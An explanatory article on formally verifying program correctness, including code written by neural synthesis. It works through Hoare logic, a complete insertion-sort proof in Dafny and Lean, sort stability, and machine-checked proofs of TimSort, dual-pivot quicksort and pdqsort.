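# Formal verification and learned programs: can neural program synthesis yield provably correct code?

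## Programs, specifications and what "learned program" can mean

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked logic, that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification allows. Neural program synthesis uses a trained model to write programs or to guide a search for them. The logic goes back to the late 1960s. Neural synthesis became an active field around 2016, and language models have since made it a common way to produce software. Whether anyone can prove the resulting programs correct depends a good deal on what kind of object the model produces.

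Suppose a language model writes a routine to sort lists of whole numbers, and the code passes a thousand tests. Another thousand passes might increase confidence in the code, but they would not establish that it sorts every list correctly. Establishing that requires a precise definition of "sorts" and an argument that also covers the untested lists.

A program, in the ordinary sense, is a text in a language whose rules determine what each step does. Edsger Dijkstra's lecture *On the reliability of programs* distinguishes this static text, which the programmer delivers, from the computations that happen when it runs, which people want to make claims about. A specification states precisely what those computations must achieve, usually through a condition on the input (the precondition) and a condition on the result (the postcondition).

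A program is correct when it meets a stated specification on every input that satisfies the precondition, so correctness has no meaning without a specification. For sorting a list *a* into a list *b*, the postcondition requires that *b*[i] ≤ *b*[j] whenever i < j, and that *b* contains exactly the items of *a*, each the same number of times. People tend to forget the second requirement. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) gives a "sorting" routine that always returns the empty list. It passes verification against the first requirement alone, since an empty list has no two items out of order.

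Preconditions often mark where machine arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic. Java's 32-bit integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest one has no positive counterpart, and Java's absolute-value function returns it unchanged. The postcondition "the result is never negative" is therefore false for one of the 4.3 billion possible inputs. Vojdani suggests either adding a precondition that excludes this input or weakening the postcondition to allow this negative result. In both cases, programmers who rely on the function can read in its specification what to expect.

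### Partial and total correctness

The standard notation dates from October 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, argued that in principle one can find out all the properties of a program from its text, by deduction. Hoare wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if condition P is true before program Q starts, condition R will be true when Q completes. The paper's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all numbers whole and non-negative:

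```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

When Hoare's program divides x = 17 by y = 5 by repeated subtraction, the remainder r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while the quotient q rises to 3. Hoare proved, with no precondition, that x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y when the program finishes. If y is 0, subtracting it leaves r unchanged, so the test 0 ≤ r is always true and the loop never ends. The theorem still holds because it covers only runs that end. Hoare acknowledged that his notation describes the results "provided that the program successfully terminates".

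A program is partially correct if any result it returns is right. Total correctness also requires the program to return a result. A routine that loops forever on every input is therefore partially correct for sorting, and for every other postcondition. Manna and Pnueli (1974), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended Hoare's method so that a single proof could establish both correctness and termination.

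The usual way to prove that a loop terminates is to find a quantity that decreases on each pass and cannot decrease forever. In the division program, r is such a quantity if a precondition rules out y = 0. *Termination*, a documentation page for the widely used verification tool Dafny, explains that the tool looks for a decreasing measure for every loop and recursive call, and can often guess it. This does not work for some loops, such as the page's example, which halves n if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. Proving that this loop terminates from every starting point is equivalent to proving the Collatz conjecture, which remains unproven. The programmer can exempt such a loop from the termination requirement, but Dafny then proves only partial correctness.

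### Testing and proof

Hoare also described how programmers at the time convinced themselves that their code worked. They tried it on particular cases and changed it when the results weren't what they wanted. Once it had worked on a fair variety of cases, they believed it would always work.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, calculated how long it would take to exhaustively test a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, in a machine at Dijkstra's university. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform, so it has to get every one right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

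Sorting is worse, because ten 32-bit integers can form 2^320 different lists, or about 2 × 10^96. Bugs are also not spread evenly over those lists. Suppose the model's routine drops repeated numbers, an easy mistake for code that stores the items in a set. A list of ten random 32-bit integers contains a repeat only about once in 95 million lists, so a thousand such tests will almost certainly miss the bug. In Vojdani's demonstration, a 1,000-input comparison of Java's absolute-value function with a verified version did find the one bad integer. But a thousand integers drawn uniformly at random would include that integer only about once in four million attempts, so a tester has to suspect beforehand where the bug is.

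Dijkstra's maxim has useful exceptions. If a program has few enough inputs, testing them all proves it correct. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* suggests narrowing the claim to make this possible. For example, a function on dates might promise to work only within 10,000 years of today, which leaves about 7 million dates to test. A theorem can also reduce an unmanageable set of inputs to a small one. A sorting network performs the same series of compare-and-swap steps whatever the data. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of n zeros and ones sorts every list of n numbers, so 1,024 tests are enough to prove a ten-item network correct. The principle depends on how a network is built, so it does not extend to arbitrary sorting routines.

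Dijkstra's wider point was that a black box can only be sampled, so anyone who wants certainty has to use its internal structure. Hoare's proof for the division program uses no particular values of x and y. The equation x = r + y × q holds after the two opening assignments, and each pass through the loop preserves it, since (r − y) + y × (1 + q) equals r + y × q. (A statement that every pass preserves is called a loop invariant.) The loop can end only when r is smaller than y. The equation and this inequality are the whole postcondition, proved for all x and y.

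This is impractical to do by hand for long programs, so programmers use an SMT solver, a program that automatically checks whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers, arrays and similar data. To prove a postcondition, the programmer uses the solver to search for values that meet the precondition but break the postcondition. If the solver establishes that there are none, the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition. If it finds some, they are a possible counterexample for the programmer to investigate. On hard formulas, the solver may run out of time.

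A verifier accepts or rejects a program together with its specification and some proof hints. Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Dafny is a language with built-in preconditions and postconditions and a verifier that relies on the SMT solver Z3. Its compiler leaves the specifications out of the executable code, so they do not slow the program down. A correct program can fail verification if it lacks a necessary hint. An article on the Dafny project's site shows a short, correct loop that finds the whole-number square root of N. Dafny cannot verify it until the programmer adds a line stating that r × r ≤ N on every pass.

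In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), someone writes the proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each step. This suits arguments that an SMT solver cannot find, but it has traditionally taken a lot of work. According to the same Dafny article, the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in Coq, are eight times as long as the compiler.

### Three things people call a learned program

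A language model wrote the twenty lines of code in the opening case. The code's origin does not affect a proof, and Hoare's rules apply to a loop in the same way whether a model or a person wrote it. A proof does require the programming language to have a mathematically defined meaning, and verification tools often support only part of a popular language. Vojdani describes a division of labour common to many current systems, in which a model generates candidates and an independent checker accepts or rejects them.

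Other systems use a conventional search to write the program and a trained model to guide the search. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) gives the example of DeepCoder, in which a neural network speeds up the search by predicting which components a program is likely to need. AlphaDev, the Google DeepMind system that found short sorting routines, also belongs to this group. The output is again program text.

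The last possibility is a procedure that exists only in a network's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Researchers trained an early design, the Neural Turing Machine (2014), to copy and sort arrays. The trained network maps an input list to an output list, but there is no sorting code to read. *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues, 2016) lists the difficulty of interpreting or verifying such a mapping among the main drawbacks of the approach, and instead presents a model trained to construct programs in a small special-purpose language.

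*RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) compares a program written as text with one held in a network's weights, on the task of completing a spreadsheet column from a few examples. Given that January becomes "jan", February "feb" and March "mar", one network writes a program that takes the first three characters and puts them in lower case, while the other produces "apr" for April directly. The system can run the written program on the three examples and discard it if it fails any of them, but the second network produces no program to run. Devlin and colleagues point out that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. A lookup table with three entries would also pass. The program's text also lets a reader deduce that a name of three or more letters always yields exactly three.

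A network has an exact meaning because its weights and layers define a mathematical function, and one can state theorems about that function. But it lacks the named variables and loops that Hoare's kind of proof uses to state what should be true at each point in a program. Latent Program Networks, a newer kind of system that *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* also discusses, are harder to classify. They represent each program as a point in a continuous space and search that space when a new task arrives. For proof, they belong with the weights, because only the network gives such a point meaning.

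Many authors reserve "program synthesis" for methods that return an explicit program and use "program induction" for networks that learn to mimic one, but *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) notes that the definitions compete. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) remarks that purely neural synthesis offers no correctness guarantees. This is true of the generator, which may produce a wrong program at any time, but one can still prove a theorem about a particular program it produces.

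### Every input, this output, or most inputs

A proof about a program text guarantees that the result meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition. This is the strongest of the usual guarantees. Machine learning normally offers average accuracy, which *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines using a probability distribution μ over inputs and a function F* that gives the right answers. A model is α-correct if it returns the right answer with probability at least α on an input drawn from μ. The best RobustFill model solved 92 percent of 205 real spreadsheet tasks, which is an estimate of this kind of accuracy. The thousand tests also give such an estimate. If the test lists were independent random draws, the result supports, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3 percent on lists from the same source.

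A program's failure rate depends heavily on where its inputs come from. The routine that drops repeated numbers fails on one random list in 95 million and on nearly every list of exam marks. Even with the right distribution, an average gives no assurance about any one input. Amit and colleagues imagine a student who gets the answer 42 from a model that scores 90 percent on algebra benchmarks. The student cannot tell from that score whether 42 is correct.

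The student needs a guarantee for a single output. A separate checking algorithm can provide one by examining the input and the answer, and it may also query the model. Amit and colleagues require this algorithm to be complete and sound. Completeness means that for every input, some honest prover can convince the checker of the right answer. Soundness means that for every input and every wrong answer, no prover, however powerful, can get the answer accepted with probability above a small number s. This probability comes from random choices during the exchange and does not depend on how typical the input is, so the guarantee also holds for strange and hostile inputs.

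Checking a sorted list requires no questions and no randomness. One pass over the result confirms the order, and a count of the items confirms that none is missing. Given a list of exam marks, the routine that drops repeats would fail this check. Its user would know to reject the list but would still not have a sorted one. How often a model passes is again an average over inputs. If its answers are accepted with probability β over inputs from μ, then it is right with probability at least β − s. The check for sorting works just as well on a network that sorts in its weights, because it uses only the input and output lists.

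## Proving that a sorting routine is correct

Suppose the language model's sorting routine is an insertion sort, one of the simplest methods. It works through the items from left to right and moves each one leftward, by swapping it with its neighbour, until the neighbour is no larger. Here a is an array of n whole numbers, at positions 0 to n − 1:

```
i := 0;
while i < n do
    j := i;
    while j > 0 and a[j−1] > a[j] do
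        swap a[j−1] and a[j];
        j := j − 1;
    i := i + 1
```

On [3,1,2] the routine swaps 3 with 1, then 3 with 2, and stops at [1,2,3]. A proof that it sorts every array must establish both parts of the postcondition for sorting, that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Useless programs can satisfy a weaker postcondition.

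### What the specification has to include

A specification that requires only ordered output accepts a routine that always returns an empty list. A routine that sorts an array in place cannot do this, because the array's length is fixed, but it can still meet the order condition without sorting the input. In a programming exercise, Appel (2013) has students replace the body of a sorting routine with code that fills the array with zeros, then prove that the new code meets the order condition. The new code turns [3,1,2] into [0,0,0], which is in order.

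The specification could also require the output to contain the same set of values as the input. This rules out returning zeros, but a set doesn't record repetitions. A program that turns the exam marks [1,1,2] into [1,2,2] would pass even though it changed one student's mark, because both arrays contain exactly the values 1 and 2.

This is why the full postcondition counts repeats. It requires the old and new arrays to have equal multisets, where a multiset records how often each value occurs. *Modular Verification of Recursive Programs*, by Apt, de Boer and Olderog, instead requires a one-to-one matching f of positions such that each new a[p] equals the old a[f(p)]. When [3,1,2] is sorted into [1,2,3], f sends positions 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 2 and 0. The postcondition must also require the new array to be in order, because a program that does nothing satisfies the counting condition.

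Mistakes can also enter when someone translates a sound definition into logic. The selection sort tutorial on the Dafny (2023) site defines order on the part of an array from `left` up to `right` as follows:

```
forall i: nat :: 0 < left <= i < right ==> a[i-1] <= a[i]
```

The tutorial then applies the definition with `left` equal to 0. The premise 0 < left is false, which makes the implication true, so every array counts as ordered, including [3,1,2]. This leaves nothing about order to prove, so Dafny still verifies the program without the invariant about order. The tutorial reports this result and offers it as an example of how effective automation can be. An empty program would also meet the tutorial's complete specification, including the multiset condition.

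Writing `left < i < right` fixes the definition. The proof then needs more invariants, such as one that no item already in place is larger than any item not yet placed. An annotated selection sort in a collection of Dafny programs on Hugging Face includes this invariant.

### Hoare triples and the rule for loops

Authors now usually write Hoare's notation as {P} S {Q}, where S is the program. Apt and Olderog (2019) explain in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* that putting braces around the conditions lets one insert further conditions between a program's statements.

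Hoare logic has a rule for each kind of statement. Under the assignment rule, whatever should be true of x after x := t must be true of t beforehand. For example, if 0 ≤ j is to hold after j := j − 1, then 0 ≤ j − 1 must hold before it, which the test j > 0 guarantees in the insertion sort. When two statements run in sequence, the first must establish the condition that the second requires. The rule of consequence allows one to strengthen a precondition or weaken a postcondition.

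For an if-statement, the postcondition has to follow in both branches. Meyer (2026), in *Celebrating Tony Hoare’s mark on computer science*, an obituary published after Hoare's death in March 2026, gives this triple as an example and states that it holds:

```
{n > 5}  if m < −3 then n := n + m else n := n − 2  {n > 1}
```

The triple doesn't hold. The first branch requires n + m > 1 whenever n > 5 and m < −3, but n = 6 and m = −10 give −4. Meyer describes the text as a first draft, and one inequality sign is probably reversed, since the triple is true if the test is m > −3. The example supports Meyer's point that people or computers can apply the rules mechanically, without relying on intuition about what a program does.

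Loops are harder because nobody knows in advance how many passes they will make. Hoare dealt with this in a single rule, where B is the loop's test, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

```
If    {P ∧ B} S {P}
then  {P} while B do S {P ∧ ¬B}
```

P is the loop invariant. One proves that a single pass preserves P, assuming that P and the test were true when the pass began. It follows that any number of passes, including none, preserves P. When the loop ends, P is still true and the test is false. The rule doesn't show how to find P, and Apt and Olderog say that finding the invariant is essential to the proof of Hoare's division program.

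Proving termination with a decreasing quantity is an older idea than Hoare's logic. Apt and Olderog describe a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers should supply assertions for others to check one by one, and a quantity that decreases until the machine stops. Turing's example computed factorials with one loop inside another. In 1967 Robert Floyd turned the idea into a formal method for flowcharts, and Hoare then adapted it to program text.

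Hoare's 1969 paper lists arrays among the subjects it does not cover. Suppose we want a[p] = 7 to be true after the assignment a[k] := 0. The text "a[p] = 7" does not contain the expression a[k], so simple substitution leaves it unchanged. This would "prove" that the assignment never affects a[p], which is false when p = k. This problem is called aliasing, which de Boer and de Gouw, in *Being and Change*, define as two different expressions referring to the same memory location. The remedy is to replace a[p] with "0 if p = k, and otherwise the old a[p]". A proof about swaps therefore splits into cases, depending on whether a position took part in the swap.

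### The proof

The outer loop's invariant has three parts:

- 0 ≤ i ≤ n.
- The first i items are in order: a[p] ≤ a[q] whenever 0 ≤ p ≤ q < i.
- The array has the same multiset of values as the original.

The inner loop needs a different statement about order, because one item is on the move and may be out of place. Its invariant is:

- 0 ≤ j ≤ i.
- a[p] ≤ a[q] whenever 0 ≤ p ≤ q ≤ i and q is not j.
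- The array has the same multiset of values as the original.

In other words, each of the first i + 1 items is at least as large as everything to its left, except possibly the moving item at position j. In *Insertion sort (arrays)*, Filliâtre verified a nearly identical program with the tool Why3 and credited this invariant to the computer scientist Xavier Leroy.

The table shows the array each time the program reaches the inner loop's test on [3,1,2].

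| i | j | Array | Inner test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | [3,1,2] | j = 0, so stop |
| 1 | 1 | [3,1,2] | 3 > 1, so swap |
| 1 | 0 | [1,3,2] | j = 0, so stop |
| 2 | 2 | [1,3,2] | 3 > 2, so swap |
| 2 | 1 | [1,2,3] | 1 is not greater than 2, so stop |

The multiset condition is true at the start because the array has not yet changed. Only swaps change the array, and a swap moves two values without changing how often any value occurs. The condition therefore stays true throughout both loops, and the rest of the proof concerns order.

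When the outer loop starts, i is 0. No items come before position 0, so none can be out of order.

When the inner loop begins, j equals i, so the inner invariant covers only values of q below i. For those values, it is the same as the outer invariant. In the fourth row of the table, for instance, it requires 1 ≤ 3 but does not constrain the 2 at position 2.

The main work is to show that a pass of the inner loop preserves its invariant. Let x be the moving item a[j] and y its left neighbour a[j−1]. The pass happens only if y > x. Afterwards x is at the old position j − 1, which is the new value of j, and y is at the old position j. Since the invariant exempts the new j, we have to check every other position q up to i:

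- If q is to the left of both items, neither a[q] nor anything before it has moved.
- If q is y's new position, the old invariant shows that everything to the left of the pair is at most y. The remaining item to the left is x, which is smaller than y.
- If q is to the right of both, the old invariant shows that a[q] is at least as large as everything to its left, including x and y. The swap changed the order of those two but kept both to the left of q.

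In the table's second swap, x is 2 and y is 3. The 3 moves to position 2, and neither of the items to its left, 1 and 2, is larger. Two of the three cases are about items that did not move. De Boer and de Gouw observe that most of the effort in such proofs goes into specifying and verifying what does not change. As for the bounds on j, the test ensures j > 0, so j is still at least 0 after it drops by 1.

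The inner loop ends when j = 0 or a[j−1] ≤ a[j]. We must now show that the first i + 1 items are all in order, including the one at j. If j is 0, nothing lies to its left. Otherwise, by the invariant, everything further left is at most a[j−1], which is at most a[j]. So the item at j is also in order, and the outer invariant is true again once i increases by 1.

The outer loop ends when i ≥ n. By the invariant, i ≤ n and the first i items are in order, so i equals n and the whole array is in order. Together with the multiset condition, this is the postcondition.

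That proves partial correctness. The program also terminates, because j decreases with each pass of the inner loop, n − i decreases with each pass of the outer loop, and neither can fall below 0. The inner loop makes at most i swaps for the item at position i, so the whole program makes at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps. For three items the limit is 3, and sorting [3,1,2] takes 2.

### How a verifier checks the proof

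Hoare's formal proof for the four assignments and one loop of the division program takes twelve lines, and Hoare remarked that "like all formal proofs, it is excessively tedious". A verifier does this work automatically, provided that somebody supplies the invariants. In Dafny, `ensures` marks a postcondition, `old` refers to the array before the call, and `modifies` gives the method permission to change it:

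```
method InsertionSort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p <= q < a.Length ==> a[p] <= a[q]
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall p, q :: 0 <= p <= q < i ==> a[p] <= a[q]
    invariant multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
  {
    var j := i;
    while j > 0 && a[j-1] > a[j]
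      invariant 0 <= j <= i
      invariant forall p, q ::
        0 <= p <= q <= i && q != j ==> a[p] <= a[q]
      invariant multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
      decreases j
    {
      a[j-1], a[j] := a[j], a[j-1];
      j := j - 1;
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The outer loop needs no `decreases` line because Dafny takes a default quantity from the loop's test, according to course notes from the University of Maryland. Here, the test compares `i` with the array's length.

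The verifier cuts the program at its loops, leaving short stretches of code with no repetition. Each stretch begins with a known condition and must end with a required one. The verifier applies the assignment rule backwards to turn each stretch into a formula about numbers and arrays, called a verification condition. For insertion sort, these formulas correspond to the steps of the proof above: each invariant holds at the start, each pass preserves it, and the outer invariant gives the postcondition at the end. The verifier also produces conditions requiring that j − 1 and j always lie within the array and that the decreasing quantities do decrease.

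The SMT solver then looks for a way to make each condition false. To check the end of the inner loop, for example, it searches for numbers and an array that satisfy all of these at once:

```
0 ≤ j ≤ i
a[p] ≤ a[q] for all 0 ≤ p ≤ q ≤ i with q ≠ j
j = 0 or a[j−1] ≤ a[j]
a[p] > a[q] for some 0 ≤ p ≤ q ≤ i
```

The second line rules out every q in the fourth line except j. Then p must be less than j, and a[p] ≤ a[j−1] ≤ a[j] contradicts the fourth line. No such numbers exist, so the condition is true for arrays of every length.

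An invariant can be true on every pass and still fail this kind of check. Suppose the programmer writes that the items before j are in order and that the items from j to i are in order. Both statements are true each time the program reaches the inner test, but they also allow the array [5,1,2] with i = 2 and j = 1. The test 5 > 1 succeeds, the swap produces [1,5,2] with j = 0, and the items from j to i are now out of order. The program can never reach the state before the swap, because 5 and 2 would have had to be in order before the 1 moved between them. But the verifier uses only the stated invariant, so it rejects the program. Leroy's invariant excludes the state because it compares items on opposite sides of position j, which would require 5 ≤ 2.

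Small changes to a program can also change how hard its proof is. Most textbook versions of insertion sort save time by copying larger items one place to the right and writing the item being inserted only at the end. On [3,1,2], this first produces [3,3,2], with the 1 held in a separate variable v. The array is then no longer a permutation of the original, so the multiset invariant is false. Filliâtre's invariant for this version is that the array would be a permutation of the original if v were put back at position j. Filliâtre remarks that, surprisingly, verifying insertion sort is harder than verifying some more efficient sorting algorithms.

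### Proof by induction on a list

In a proof assistant, people usually write the algorithm as a recursive function on lists, without an array or any variables that change. In Lean, `x :: l` means the list with first item x followed by the list l:

```
def ins (x : Int) : List Int → List Int
  | []     => [x]
  | y :: l => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: l else y :: ins x l

def isort : List Int → List Int
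  | []     => []
  | x :: l => ins x (isort l)
```

On [3,1,2], `isort` inserts 2 into the empty list, then 1 into [2], then 3 into [1,2]. Because `isort` has no loops, the proof uses induction on the list instead of loop invariants. It establishes a claim for the empty list, then for x :: l, assuming the claim holds for l.

Two lemmas are enough. The first is that `ins x l` contains exactly the items of l plus one more x, which follows by induction because each branch of the function keeps every item. The second is that if l is in order, so is `ins x l`. For the empty list, the result is [x], which is in order. For y :: l with x ≤ y, placing x in front keeps the list in order because y is at most everything after it. If x > y, `ins x l` is in order by the induction hypothesis, and it remains to show that y is at most every item in it. By the first lemma, these items are x and the items of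 l, and y is at most each of them. A final induction on the input list then proves both parts of the specification for `isort`.

Lean accepts the functions as terminating because each recursive call is on a shorter piece of the input. The person writing the proof has to choose the lemmas and say where to use induction, although automated tactics can fill in many of the steps. Lean has verified a function that builds new lists. If the running program sorts an array in place, someone still has to prove that program correct, either directly or by showing that it agrees with the function.

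Quicksort, which Hoare invented, rearranges an array so that smaller items come before larger ones, then calls itself on each of the two parts. Foley and Hoare (1971) proved it correct by hand in *Proof of a Recursive Program*. According to Apt and Olderog, Foley and Hoare's specification required the chosen section of the array to end up in order and to be a permutation of its original contents, with everything outside the section unchanged.

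The proof depended on a new rule for recursion, which allows one to prove that a procedure has a property by assuming that the recursive calls inside it already have that property. Hoare described this as "the use of the desired conclusion as a hypothesis". The rule is sound for partial correctness, although it sounds circular, because a call that finishes contains only finitely many calls, and the innermost ones make no further calls. Termination needs a separate argument, and Foley and Hoare gave only an informal one for Quicksort. Apt and colleagues later gave a formal proof, using the distance between the ends of the array section being sorted as the decreasing quantity.

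Apt and colleagues also separated the two parts of the specification, which Foley and Hoare had proved together. They first proved that Quicksort only permutes its section and then used this to prove order. After the array has been split, the items on the left are all at most those on the right. Sorting the left part preserves this because it only rearranges the same items. Certezeanu, Drossopoulou and colleagues verified a version of Quicksort in Dafny in *Quicksort Revisited*, and much of their manual work concerned the same fact. Dafny needed help with four of the eighteen assertions in their code. Two of the four lemmas they supplied state that rearranging a section keeps its items on the correct side of the pivot, the value used to split the array. The list proof has a counterpart in F*'s *Case Study* on Quicksort, where the correctness lemma calls itself on the two parts just as the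 sorting function does.

### Greater, or greater or equal

The proof would still work, with the same specification and invariants, if the language model had written `a[j-1] >= a[j]` in the inner loop. Preserving the invariant requires only that x is at most y when the two swap places, and the new test guarantees this. If the loop stops with j > 0, then `a[j-1] < a[j]`, which is more than the proof needs. Each pass still reduces j by 1, so the loop still terminates.

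The change makes no detectable difference to the result when sorting plain whole numbers, since one 2 is the same as another, but it matters when sorting records. Suppose a teacher has an alphabetical list of students, Ann with mark 2, Bob with mark 2 and Cleo with mark 1, and sorts it by mark. The original routine returns Cleo, Ann, Bob. The altered one swaps Ann and Bob when it compares their equal marks, and returns Cleo, Bob, Ann. Both outputs are in order by mark and contain the same three records.

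A sort is stable if items that compare as equal keep their original order. People rely on this when they sort by one column and then another, and Java's library uses a stable method, TimSort, for sorting objects. The altered insertion sort always reverses equal items, because it moves each one in front of all the equal items before it. It also makes 499,500 needless swaps on 1,000 equal items, where the original makes none. The postcondition mentions neither the order of equal items nor the number of steps.

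Stability is easy to misjudge by eye. The Dafny tutorial suggests that readers might try to prove that selection sort is stable, but the version it presents is not. On the teacher's list, it finds the lowest mark and swaps Cleo with Ann, which puts Ann behind Bob. Appel's insertion sort is also unstable. Its main loop looks stable because it moves items only past strictly larger ones, but an earlier loop swaps the smallest item into the first position, which again puts Ann behind Bob. The Lean version inserts later items first, so a new item should stop in front of its equals. The comparison x ≤ y ensures this, and changing ≤ to < would make the sort unstable.

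Whether to require stability depends on the use. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, explicitly leave it out, which is sensible for their short routines on bare numbers. For the teacher's list, the specification should require that, for each mark, the sequence of students with that mark is the same before and after sorting. This can replace the multiset condition because it implies that no record has been added or lost. Together with order by mark, it allows exactly one output for each input.

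The stronger condition can also replace the multiset condition in both loop invariants, though an SMT-based verifier would probably need a lemma about picking out the records with a given mark. With the original test, every swap exchanges neighbours with different marks, so the sequence of records with each mark stays the same. If the test is `>=`, the proof fails at the swap, and Ann and Bob are a counterexample.

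## Verified sorting in production libraries

Insertion sort is slow on long arrays, so standard libraries combine it with faster methods. Java sorts arrays of objects with TimSort, a mix of insertion sort and merging that originated in Python. Programmers had used and tested TimSort for years before researchers tried to prove it correct in 2015 and found that it could crash. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) describes in full the bug and the proof that followed.

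### How TimSort could crash

TimSort takes advantage of any order the array already has. It scans the array from left to right and divides it into runs, which are stretches already in order. It reverses descending runs and uses insertion sort to lengthen short ones, so that on long arrays every run except perhaps the last has at least 16 items. It pushes the length of each run onto a stack and merges neighbouring runs as it goes.

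A comment in the Java code gave two conditions that the stack should satisfy after each round of merging: every run should be longer than the next one, and longer than the next two combined. These conditions limit how many runs the stack can hold. When TimSort adds a fifth run, the four already there must have at least 52, 34, 17 and 16 items, or 119 in total, and the new run has at least one. Five runs therefore require an array of at least 120 items. The minimum lengths grow so quickly that 39 entries are enough for the longest array Java allows, and the programmers reserved 40.

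However, the merging code checked only the last three runs. Suppose the stack holds runs of 120, 80, 25 and 20 items, which satisfy both conditions, and TimSort adds a run of 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the code merges the 25 and the 20, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30. Merging then stops because the last three runs pass the check, as 80 is more than 45 + 30 and 45 is more than 30. But the full stack now violates one of the conditions, because 120 is less than 80 + 45.

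The researchers used KeY, a Java verifier that executes a program on symbols instead of particular values and lets a person supply any proof steps it can't find. KeY could not prove that merging restores both conditions. The proof failed at the condition on the fourth run from the end, which is the position of the 120 in the example.

A broken condition does no harm by itself, since TimSort merges all the remaining runs at the end, but it allows shorter runs and therefore more of them. De Gouw and colleagues worked out how to build arrays that break the conditions as often as possible. One with 67,108,864 items needed 41 stack entries, but Java had reserved only 40, so the program stopped with an error. They found no smaller array that would crash it, and the arrays that crash it have a very intricate structure, which explains why extensive testing had missed the bug.

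After an earlier bug report, Java's developers had raised the number of stack entries for medium-sized arrays from 19 to 24 without correcting the merging code. Android had not copied that change, so its version could crash on an array of 65,536 items.

### Two repairs

The researchers' preferred repair adds one test so that the code checks the last four runs. This is enough because a merge near the end of the stack can't break the conditions further back. They proved in KeY that the repaired code restores both conditions for the whole stack and never runs out of stack entries. Python and several other projects corrected the merging code. Android used a different fix, which the researchers also verified.

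OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, kept the old merging code and reserved more entries for the stack of runs. De Gouw and colleagues had suggested this as an alternative but didn't favour it, because nobody knew a correct invariant for the old code. The new sizes relied on their pen-and-paper worst-case analysis, which included a lemma that wrongly stated that the conditions on run lengths never fail at two neighbouring runs. Runs with lengths in the proportions 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27 leave the stack at 109, 83, 56, 28 and 27, where 109 is less than 83 + 56 and 83 is less than 56 + 28. In 2018, Auger, Jugé and colleagues reported in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* a further bug in the Java version that can make the sort fail at runtime.

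The machine-checked proof shows that the repaired TimSort terminates and throws no uncaught exception, but not that it sorts correctly. Its top-level postcondition is `true`, which an empty method would also satisfy. The researchers had planned to prove the full postcondition for sorting, and stability, but gave this up after finding the bug. They also removed a branch that throws an exception when the user's comparison function is inconsistent, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

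### Fuller proofs of faster sorts

For plain numbers, Java uses dual-pivot quicksort, which picks two pivots and splits the array into three parts. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues (2017) used KeY to prove that Java's implementation puts the array in order, keeps the same items, changes nothing else in memory, terminates and throws no exception. The proof covers only the quicksort, which is one of four sorting methods in a Java class of more than 3,000 lines. Before starting, the researchers split the code into smaller methods, which they say did not change its behaviour.

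This proof also exposed a false comment. When some of the items sampled as possible pivots are equal, the library uses a single pivot. According to the comment, partitioning then separates the items that are smaller than the pivot, equal to it and larger. Beckert and colleagues verified a slightly simplified version of this code and found that an item equal to the pivot can end up among the larger ones. The output is still correct, because the library later sorts that part, which moves the stray item to its left end. TimSort's false comment, by contrast, had concealed a crash. One more comparison would make the comment in this code true, but the code ran faster without it in an informal test.

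The GNU C++ library uses introsort, which begins as quicksort, switches to heapsort if the recursion goes too deep, and finishes with insertion sort. The Boost libraries offer pdqsort, which adds shortcuts for patterns such as stretches already in order. In *Efficient Verified Implementation of Introsort and Pdqsort*, Lammich (2020) used the proof assistant Isabelle to write and verify new versions that follow the originals closely. Verifying the C++ code itself would have required a formal definition of much of C++.

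Lammich used stepwise refinement. He first described each algorithm as operations on mathematical lists, with numbers of any size, and proved that it sorts. He then replaced the lists with arrays and the numbers with 64-bit integers, proving at each step that the new program does what the previous one did. The final program is in LLVM's intermediate language, which compilers such as Clang turn into machine code. The main proof for pdqsort uses only the specifications of its subroutines. For example, the partitioning routine must put smaller items before the pivot and larger ones after it, but can use any method to do so. A programmer can therefore substitute a faster partitioning routine and prove only that routine correct.

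Lammich compared the verified sorts with the originals on arrays of 100 million integers and 10 million strings. Apart from one slow result on already sorted integers, the times differed by less than 20 percent, and the verified version was often faster. The comparison somewhat favours the verified pdqsort on integers, because Lammich turned off an optimised partitioning method in Boost's version that the proof did not yet cover.

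The 2020 proofs did not cover running time either, although the C++ standard requires sorting to take at most on the order of n log n steps. Lammich pointed out that LLVM's own C++ library failed this requirement, with a quadratic worst case that its developers had not fixed by April 2020. Haslbeck and Lammich later proved the n log n bound for introsort in *For a Few Dollars More* (2021). The Isabelle-LLVM project also lists a 2024 paper by Lammich on parallel sorting.

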